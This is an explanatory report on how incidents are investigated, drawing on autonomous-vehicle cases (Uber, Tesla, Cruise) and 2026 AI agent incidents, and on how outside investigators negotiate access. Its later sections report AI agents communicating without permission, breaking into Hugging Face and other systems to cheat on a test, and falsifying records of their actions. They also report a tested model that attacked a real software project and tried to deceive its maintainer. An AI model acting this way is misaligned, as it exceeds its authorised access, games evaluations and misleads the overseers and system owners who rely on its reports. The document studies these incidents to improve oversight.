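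Federal law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages but not out of criminal trials, as the next safety driver's lawyer will know. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, advises employers in *Preparing for an OSHA Interview Under the Current Administration* to end an interview immediately if it seems to be heading towards a criminal case. Korris (2011), in *Plaintiffs' committee wants past testimony admitted in BP suits*, reported that by October 2011 some Deepwater Horizon witnesses who had testified to the Coast Guard's inquiry were refusing to testify again in case they incriminated themselves.

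Some evidence suggests that prosecutions also discourage people from reporting incidents. Dutch prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 near miss at Amsterdam's airport that injured nobody. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, writes that the number of incidents controllers reported then fell by about half. This is one case without a comparison group, so the drop may have had other causes.

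Prosecutors could reduce the damage by granting use immunity, which bars them from using a witness's statement, or anything they learn from it, against her. They may still charge her on independent evidence, but they must be able to prove that it didn't come from her statement. In Tempe they had the video and the streaming records, so a promise not to use the interview might not have weakened their case much. AI incidents usually leave detailed logs too. Granting immunity is harder when the operator's admission is the only evidence of a crime.

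### Just culture and its critics

Under a "just culture", an idea the psychologist James Reason popularised in the 1990s, an employer does not punish honest mistakes but does punish recklessness and deliberate harm. EU aviation law defines it as not punishing people for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but not tolerating gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, added a middle category for risky habits whose danger people no longer notice, and recommends coaching people who have them.

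A common test of blame is whether another person with the same training, in the same position, might have done the same. Another operator plainly might have pressed "P" after a familiar error message, as the Therac-25 operator did. Vasquez's case is harder. She broke a rule she knew by streaming a programme, but Uber had caught 18 other operators using phones, even though it seldom checked. Her conduct could count as recklessness or as a bad habit that Uber had allowed to spread. Either way, Uber needed to know why its operators were using their phones.

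Critics say that a just culture shields negligence. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can call almost anything an honest mistake, and a victim's family may find that nobody is held accountable for the death. Dekker raises the separate problem that someone has to decide where honest error ends. That person usually decides after the event, knowing how badly it turned out, and is often a manager whose own decisions are in question.

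The first criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an employer's promise does not bind a prosecutor or prevent a family from suing. Dekker's criticism is more serious. To address it, a company should name the people who will decide before an incident occurs, include someone from outside the operator's chain of command, and apply the same test to managers. At Uber, the test would have covered the decision to remove the second operator while hardly anyone was watching the videos of the remaining one.

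### An interview with an AI agent's supervisor

In the case of the deleted customer records, the interviewer should meet the on-call engineer on Wednesday afternoon, once she has slept and written down her own account, and before she sees the draft timeline or the agent's explanation of its actions. Neither her manager nor the company's lawyer should attend. She may bring her own lawyer, or a colleague who had nothing to do with the incident. The interviewer could begin like this:

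> I'm trying to find out why this happened and how to stop it happening again. I have no say in discipline. The company has promised in writing not to punish you for an honest mistake, or for telling me about one. That promise doesn't cover deliberate harm or lying to me. I can't promise that a court or prosecutor will never get hold of what you say. If that worries you, we can stop now so you can talk to your own lawyer. You can also skip a question or take a break. May I record this? If you'd rather I didn't, my colleague will take notes. You'll be able to correct the transcript.

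The rest of the interview might take an hour and a half.

| Minutes | What the interviewer does |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | Asks her to picture where she was sitting on Tuesday, what was on her screens and what else she was doing. "Tell me everything from the start of your shift, even if it seems unimportant." Does not interrupt. |
| 30 to 45 | Asks her to sketch her screens and mark where she was looking, then to go backwards from the moment she stopped the agent. |
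| 45 to 65 | Asks about ordinary days. "How many agents do you watch at once? How often does this one ask for your approval, and what do you do when you're busy? Which alarms do people ignore? When did you last practise stopping it?" |
| 65 to 80 | Shows her the logs for the first time and asks her to help explain any differences from her account. |
| 80 to 90 | "Has anything like this happened before? Whom did you tell, and what did they say? What should I have asked you?" |

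The operator's account may differ from the logs because she misremembers, because a clock is wrong or because she is lying, so the interviewer should ask about any difference without accusing her. If her answers begin to suggest a crime, the interviewer should stop and remind her that she can see a lawyer.

The operator will probably remember more over the next few days, so the interviewer should call her a week later. The investigators should keep the recording of the interview themselves, and it should not go in her personnel file.

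## Getting the facts from a company that controls the evidence

An operator can describe what she saw on her screen, but her employer usually holds the logs, the video and the list of everyone else on shift. To get them, an investigator can invite the company to cooperate, rely on a law that requires it to report, or issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to produce documents or testimony. US transport investigators have for decades invited companies to cooperate and kept subpoenas in reserve.

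### How the NTSB brings a manufacturer in

The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It cannot employ an expert on every engine and braking system, so it borrows experts from the companies that made or operated the equipment. Each company becomes a "party" to the investigation in four steps.

1. At a first meeting near the scene, the lead investigator chooses the parties. A company qualifies only if it can supply people with the right technical knowledge.
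2. The company names a coordinator senior enough to answer requests quickly. Everyone it sends signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold anything relevant.
3. NTSB staff lead small groups that each examine one part of the evidence. Members sign the group's notes before they leave, and a member who disagrees writes the objection on them.
4. The company may comment on its groups' draft factual reports and propose findings, but NTSB staff analyse the facts without it.

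The NTSB's ban on lawyers and insurers' representatives leaves the work to engineers, who can answer a technical question without first considering a lawsuit. The agency also excludes executives who have no expertise to offer and, with rare exceptions, outside consultants. Guidance from the NTSB (2024) bars the parties' lawyers and communications staff from the evening meetings where groups report their progress. A witness may still bring a lawyer to her own interview.

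Participants need the lead investigator's permission to share what they learn with colleagues outside the investigation, and can ask for it if other users of the product need a warning. Until the NTSB adopts its final report, only the NTSB may release findings, and the company may not publish its own analysis. Companies mark their trade secrets. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, the NTSB may share these with other parties during the investigation but must keep them as confidential as it can.

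In return, the company gets some protection in court, because the U.S. Code keeps the NTSB's report on the probable cause out of damages suits. Investigators' factual reports can still go before a jury, as eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* explains. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge threw out the NTSB's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. An engineer who helps the NTSB therefore knows that a jury will not hear its opinion of her company's design, though it may hear the facts she supplied.

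The obvious weakness is that the engineers still work for the company under investigation. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, warned in 1999 that this conflict of interest grows with the size of the expected lawsuits. Victims' families cannot be parties to the investigation, so the company also sees the evidence long before they do.

### Tesla at Mountain View

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang, 38, died when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. He was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation.

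According to *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018), Tesla wrote on March 27 that it would share no more details until the investigation ended. Three days later it disclosed that Autopilot had been on, that the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash. In April, after his family hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming him.

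According to a letter from NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk (NTSB, 2018), Sumwalt explained the rules to Musk by telephone on April 6 and warned that breaking them usually ended a company's party status. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Tesla issued its next statement around April 10 without consulting the NTSB, and Sumwalt considered it incomplete and speculative. He told Musk on April 11 that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation.

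Tesla said it had already withdrawn. It said the NTSB had demanded that it stay silent for the 12 to 24 months of the investigation while misleading claims about Autopilot circulated. It also accused the agency of releasing partial information itself and caring more about headlines than safety.

Two years is a long time for a company to leave accusations unanswered, and the NTSB could have offered to publish agreed facts sooner. But Tesla's own statements were a poor substitute. Tesla wrote that cars with Autopilot hardware had one death per 320 million miles, compared with one per 86 million for all vehicles. This comparison did not explain why this car had steered into a barrier. It also counted miles driven with Autopilot off, and it compared fairly new, expensive cars with vehicles of every age and price.

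The NTSB later established that Huang had complained to his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before. In 2020 it concluded that Autopilot had steered the car off course and that Huang, probably distracted by a game on his phone, had not reacted. It also criticised how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention.

When Tesla lost party status, it lost its place inside the investigation, but it remained free to speak publicly and paid no fine. The NTSB could still subpoena Tesla and continued to work with it on two other Tesla investigations. The threat of expulsion works only if a company values access to the investigation more than publicity.

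### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

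Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told regulators. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), lets readers follow the information almost hour by hour. The two other main regulators were the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationwide.

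| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late evening, October 2 | A contractor at the scene sees blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and photographs the trail. |
| 2:14 a.m., October 3 | The car's full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, becomes available. Nobody receives a notification. |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matthew Wood, an engineering director, posts in a chat channel with 77 members that the car drove on after it first stopped. He confirms to a colleague that he believes the woman was underneath. |
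| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. |
| 6:28 a.m. | A link to the full video appears in the chat channel. |
| 10:30 a.m. | Six employees brief NHTSA. The video freezes, and nobody mentions the dragging. |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the DMV. Again nobody mentions it. |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video. |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files its first written crash report with NHTSA, which leaves the dragging out. |
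| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials watch the full video without interruption. One asks whether the car is moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise says yes. |

Cruise's staff had agreed to play the video and let it "speak for itself". They would discuss the dragging if a regulator asked. They were also preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and they kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, hours after senior staff knew it had not.

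The plan depended on the video playing properly. After the NHTSA meeting, one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Staff marked the question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in their notes. Nobody called NHTSA to explain what it had missed. The DMV insisted that the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the whole video, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer could not settle who was right. The DMV eventually learned about the dragging from another government agency.

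### Where the knowledge stopped

More than 100 employees had received the information before the briefings, but several of those who briefed officials said they did not have it. The vice president who briefed the mayor's office said she first noticed the second movement while showing the video, although the attendance list included her in the 6 a.m. meeting. Cruise's chief legal officer said he did not know about it before the DMV meeting, and that he did not really watch the video because he was watching the regulators' faces.

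The written reports failed at a more junior level. Cruise had left them largely to a paralegal, who said nobody had told him about the dragging. He sent his draft for approval to three people, including the deputy general counsel, who that same morning had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". None of them added the dragging. A week later, when an updated report was due, he asked colleagues in a chat for any news of the incident, particularly the woman's condition. Someone answered "Unfortunately no", meaning only her condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered the whole incident and told NHTSA that there were no updates. Cruise did not describe the dragging to NHTSA in writing until November, after GM had pressed it to.

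Some of the people closest to the crash never spoke to Quinn Emanuel. Remote operators in Arizona had been connected to the car, and in mid-October a Cruise employee took notes on what they remembered. One had seen the woman thrown onto the car and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after December 14, when Cruise announced it was laying off 24% of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also failed to interview four contractors who had been at the scene.

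Quinn Emanuel did not think the missing interviews were essential. That is fair for what executives told regulators on October 3, because the messages and meeting notes are detailed. But the firm also wrote that, apart from the contractor's photographs, it knew of no conclusive evidence that any employee knew about the dragging on the night it happened. Interviews with the remote operators might have provided some.

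### Findings and penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which counted in its favour, but colleagues recalled, mostly at second hand, that a participant in the DMV meeting had been relieved that officials missed the dragging.

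Quinn Emanuel's inquiry had other limits. The firm did not interview the regulators or assess the safety of the cars, it was still reviewing documents when it published its report, and GM was a joint client. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, pointed out that the report does not describe GM's internal discussions, even though GM had urged Cruise to correct the record.

Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had admitted giving NHTSA a false record in order to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, a crime that requires intent. The charge concerned Cruise's written report, while Quinn Emanuel had focused mainly on the meetings, so the two conclusions do not directly contradict each other. But someone who had read only the law firm's report would have thought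 Cruise's conduct was less serious.

Cruise faced four main penalties:

- The DMV suspended its permits to run cars without a driver on October 24, 2023.
- The CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement in June 2024. Cruise had first offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 fine in November 2024 and agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

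The fines come to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise stopped all its driverless operations, recalled 950 vehicles and lost most of its senior leaders, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its taxi business.

The prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing its findings, sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. They also gave it credit for no longer employing the people it held responsible. This could encourage companies to dismiss people quickly, which would make those people harder to interview and would frighten the colleagues who remain.

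### Crash reports and their redactions

The report that Cruise got wrong was compulsory. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a system like Autopilot, was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. They had to include a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Some Cruise employees thought they had to describe only the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with the word "after".

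NHTSA publishes data from the reports but lets companies ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but outside researchers and other companies whose cars have the same problem may see only the date, place, speed and injuries. In 2025, Tesla withheld the narratives for crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, while Waymo let NHTSA publish its narratives.

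A company may have a good reason to hide a software version, since competitors could use it to track the company's progress. Hiding a whole narrative is harder to justify. "The car stopped, then moved forward with a pedestrian underneath" reveals no engineering secrets. Cruise published an outside engineering firm's analysis of its crash with the confidential parts removed, and a company could do the same with a narrative of a few sentences.

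NHTSA's relaxed version of the order took effect on June 16, 2025, and was still in force at the start of 2026. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer have to file the ten-day update. Minor crashes of driverless cars go into a monthly report if they cause more than $1,000 of damage. The longer deadline may produce better first reports, but it would not have solved Cruise's problem, because a week after the crash the paralegal still did not know what Wood had worked out in about six hours.

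### Benavides v. Tesla

Companies can also fail to produce data they have. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. A police investigator later took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted, according to The Washington Post. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find the file. In 2024 the lawyers' expert recovered the deleted data from a copy of the computer's memory. The data showed what the car had detected before the crash, and accompanying records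 showed that Tesla had received the file. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. Its lawyer told the jury that the company had been clumsy but had not deliberately hidden anything.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla one-third responsible, which made it liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

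The plaintiffs could check Tesla's answer because they had access to the physical computer. When an AI model runs in its developer's data centre, the victim has no such computer to examine. The victim may have server logs showing what an agent did to its systems, but only the developer has the agent's instructions and reasoning. If the developer says these no longer exist, an outsider has to find somebody who saw them.

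### OpenAI's late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI disclosed several incidents late. It confirmed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, as Koch and two co-authors complained. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the company had reportedly known for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and disclosed it only after independent researchers did. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misconduct by its agents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded,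 "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

The dates in the Medicare case don't show how long anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. Staff may have found it in June and waited to report it, or found it in September while searching old logs. The first would be a failure to report and the second a failure to monitor, and they would need different remedies. An investigator should therefore ask who first noticed something odd and when, as well as the dates of the breach and the notice.

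The victim also loses evidence during a three-month delay. An administrator in Canberra who noticed strange traffic in June may have blamed it on a faulty script, and by September she might not remember it and the portal's logs might be gone. A developer may need a few days to check what its agent did, but it should then tell the system's owner, who has to fix it.

### The 2026 subpoenas

Around the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, Nolan reported. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's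 executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

These agencies can ask a court to enforce their demands, which no outside research group can do. But they are investigating whether companies broke the law, so the companies' lawyers will manage every answer. Executives may also be the wrong witnesses. At Cruise, the chief executive wrote on the day of the suspension that he had received "inconsistent reports" of what his staff had told regulators. Under FTC rules, a company that receives a demand for testimony can generally choose who speaks for it unless the agency names a person, so the FTC has to identify the engineer who watched the agent before it can demand her testimony.

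### Requests, reports and subpoenas compared

| Method | Speed | Completeness | Effect on candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Can begin within hours. Cruise briefed NHTSA 13 hours after its crash. | The company chooses what to show and whom to send. | Good if engineers attend and the investigator assigns no blame. The company can stop at any time. |
| Mandatory report | As fast as the deadline, if the company notices the incident and decides that it qualifies. | Covers what the form asks for. The author may know little. | Encourages careful wording. A false report can be a crime. |
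| Subpoena | Usually weeks or months, and longer if the company fights it in court. | Potentially the best, provided the agency knows what and whom to ask for. | Makes companies defensive, but gives a nervous employee a reason to speak that her employer cannot easily object to. |

Cruise's CPUC case falls between the last two. The commission sent a data request on October 5 and got the full video two weeks later, on the day it was due. Cruise's written answer described the car pulling over without mentioning the woman underneath it.

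The three methods work best in combination. A short compulsory notice, due within a day or so, would establish that an incident had happened and list who was present. Engineers could then cooperate under rules like the NTSB's, which would exclude lawyers from the room and keep the agency's conclusions from being used in damages suits. The agency would reserve its subpoena for a company that left somebody off the list. Using all three methods would be expensive, so a small regulator would have to save the combination for serious incidents. But requiring names in the first notice would cost very little and would prevent a company from deciding alone which of its staff count as witnesses.

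### Checking for missing witnesses

An investigator who receives a company's account can look for the people it leaves out.

- Compare the interview list with the shift rota, the members of the incident chat, the remote operators' connection records and the contractors' invoices. Ask for a reason for every name that appears in the records but not on the list.
- Ask who has left since the incident or will leave soon, and interview them first. Ask for personal contact details before the company closes their accounts.
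- Take the most damaging fact and find out who knew it first, whom they told, and when. Then read everything the company sent out after that time. At Cruise, this check would have exposed the first NHTSA report in minutes.
- Ask whoever wrote the report where each fact came from. If the author only read a database or asked in a chat, speak to the people who were there.
- Compare what the company gave to different agencies, customers and insurers. Ask for drafts, talking points and notes of preparatory meetings, though lawyers may claim privilege over some of them.
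- If the company says that data is missing, ask for the record of its creation, transfer and deletion, and for the name of the technician who looked for it.
- Before the report goes out, show it to two or three people who were on duty, without their managers, and ask what it leaves out.

In the case of the deleted customer records, suppose the company sends the investigator interviews with the on-call engineer, her manager and the head of security. The chat channel has eleven members, and the first message, at 14:21, is from the support contractor, whose job ended on Friday and whose account no longer exists. The timeline begins at 14:32, when the engineer stopped the agent, so the investigator should ask the contractor what he saw in the eleven minutes before that and whether anyone answered his message.

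## Setting the terms for outside investigators at an AI company

The release letter frees the contractor to answer questions, but the investigator will also want to read the company's logs, question people who still work there and publish what she finds. An outside research group has no subpoena power, so it has to negotiate for all of this. It should do so before its first visit, while it can still decline to take part.

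OpenAI's Hugging Face incident led to the best-documented bargain of this kind. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated without permission, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test, and in some cases falsified records of what they had done. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, work at its offices. They described the attack and their working conditions in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026.

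| Term | What to settle | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which questions the investigator may answer | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' conduct. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. |
| Dates | Which period the inquiry covers, and who chooses it | OpenAI chose June 26 to July 13. |
| Records | What the investigator may see, and whether she can search for it herself | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems. |
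| Access to staff | Whom she may question, and whether anyone else attends | They spoke with nine researchers "in some depth". |
| Length of stay | How long she has, and whether she can return | Two days at first, and six in the end, over three visits |
| Payment | Who pays for her time and computing | No fee. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. |
| Redaction right | What the company may remove, and on what grounds | OpenAI could remove any non-public information. |
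| Right to state what the company withheld | Whether she may publish the terms, the refusals and the gaps | They could describe the main terms and say whether important information was missing. |
| Protection for employees who help | What staff may share, and what happens if they make a mistake | Neither side has published any such protection. |

### Questions and dates

Six of the seven questions resembled ones that METR had already publicly proposed for inquiries like this. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. That was a fair question, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. But METR had also proposed asking how training produces such behaviour and whether an incident belongs to a wider pattern, and the agreement left out both questions.

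One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain why so many had joined in. Because of the omission, METR could report the remark but not pursue it, even though an investigator trying to prevent the next incident would have wanted to start there.

OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and July 13 because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's own account supports the second date. But OpenAI had said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Several researchers also told the investigators about the earlier message boards. The investigators could report this, but it was outside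 the period they had agreed to examine.

Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. On September 9, Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Sam Altman to ask whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information and whether it had given them data about the wiki. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data for only one week. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven days. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". A colleague who knew this in July could have warned the investigators that their period was too short, but they would still have needed OpenAI's consent to extend it.

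A company can reasonably limit the period an investigation covers, because an inquiry has to end. It should let the investigator look further back when a witness or a record points to an earlier cause, and it should publish any refusal to allow this.

### Records and time

For the first two visits, OpenAI chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators noted in their second draft that this left gaps. OpenAI invited them back and ran a simpler search designed to find every agent that had used the main message board. It gave them 1,196 transcripts from this search, some of which they already had.

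The investigators then tested whether the new set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that sent it. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any investigator can use the same test when a company selects the evidence, by taking a sample from one set of records and checking how much of the sample appears in another.

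OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back. The later visits changed the report substantially, and the investigators learned only on the third that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. But they had no right to those visits, and if OpenAI had been less cooperative, the public would have had a report based on two days' work.

Even six days was too little time to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed no case of the model lying, but could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. An investigator should ask to use at least one model from another developer.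 The company could keep the transcripts secure by running an openly available model on its own computers.

### Access to staff

The visitors asked to speak with researchers investigating the incident, and found them forthcoming when questioned about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the data together. Researchers in this role can explain the evidence, but they may not include whoever was watching the tests when the agents first misbehaved.

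A frontline witness could have said which alarms went off that week and why nobody stopped the agents sooner, but the agreement excluded questions about safeguards. An investigator who accepts a narrow scope may therefore have no reason to interview the people who know most about how the company lost control.

### Redactions and the wish to be invited back

The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, so the authors paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved in the attack. The authors marked that gap and wrote on the first page that, apart from the marked gaps, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

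Such a statement is useful because readers learn whether the authors think a removal mattered, without learning the secret. But it covers only the authors' conclusions, so it could be true even if information relevant to an excluded question, such as the company's safeguards, is missing.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors made corrections and changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone. In a footnote, METR explained that its work depends on good relations with AI companies and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions.

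This admission suggests that refusing a fee is not enough to make investigators independent. METR took no payment, but it still needed OpenAI's permission for the next inquiry. A company that can refuse the next inquiry can influence a report's wording without removing a line. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it can investigate without an invitation. Until AI investigators have a similar right, they could file their first complete draft with a regulator or an independent board committee, which could see what changed before publication.

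### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported the researchers' accounts.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Own account of the dismissal |
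|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry | The company told him that it no longer trusted him because of the way he communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | The company told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing its intellectual property. |
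| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team, who coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up | The company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. |

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about the company's Astra model to the news site The Information, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They warned that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and might become an excuse to give outside auditors less access. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outsiders, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere.

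OpenAI denied retaliation, saying in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that they had mishandled information in other settings besides their dealings with an outside evaluator. The company also gave reporters an internal memo that strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

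Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of sensitive information, but they disagree about whether that was the real reason. When the two sides made these statements, OpenAI had not disclosed what information it meant, who had received it or which rules the three had broken. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, the company had a legitimate security interest, though that would not settle whether Korbak had permission to discuss it. METR declined to comment.

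The public evidence does not show who is right. Many people suspected retaliation because two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and all three lost their jobs at about the same time. But an inquiry into one leak might also have turned up unrelated breaches, and the accusation against Wang had nothing to do with METR. The letter adds that Balesni took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". So he did share some materials, and the dispute in his case may be about whether he had permission or had removed enough detail.

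Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and that he would demand information from the company. In November OpenAI agreed to further work with METR, so the researchers' worst fear for METR did not come true. But the company also began restricting which employees could talk freely to some of its outside assessors.

### Why a liaison needs a written list

A liaison's job is to give outsiders confidential information, which could get an employee dismissed if they did it without permission. If a manager gives that permission only by saying "help them with whatever they need", the manager may later remember it more narrowly, and the liaison will have no document to prove otherwise.

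The liaison also has to make many small decisions quickly. Suppose an investigator asks why a set of transcripts leaves out 40 agents. The answer might be that they ran on a different cluster of computers, and the liaison would have to describe part of the company's infrastructure to explain why that matters. The investigators leave the next evening, so she has little time to ask a lawyer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Korbak faced a choice like this, or what permission he had.

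The law gives little protection to anyone who talks to a private group. Nolan reported that even Charlie Bullock, who favours protecting AI whistleblowers, thinks it probably shouldn't. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promised to protect staff from retaliation for raising concerns in good faith, but the promise is about concerns raised through the company's own channels. An employee who answers a technical question from METR may not be raising a concern.

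A written list would also protect the company. If an employee disclosed something plainly outside it, the company could point to the list, and outsiders would have less reason to suspect the company of punishing her for being helpful.

### An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

An outside organisation is in a stronger position when it ran the test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

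In October, each organisation published an analysis. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

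The institute's staff had been running the test, so it did not have to ask Anthropic who the witnesses were. But it had chosen the test conditions, which gave it a reason to go easy on itself. Anthropic could examine the model's behaviour in more depth, but had its own reputation to protect. Readers can check the two analyses against each other.

The Hugging Face attack also led to two reports, but they were less independent of each other. METR relied on OpenAI for its data, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

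### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for this work, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). At the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over the companies' decisions.

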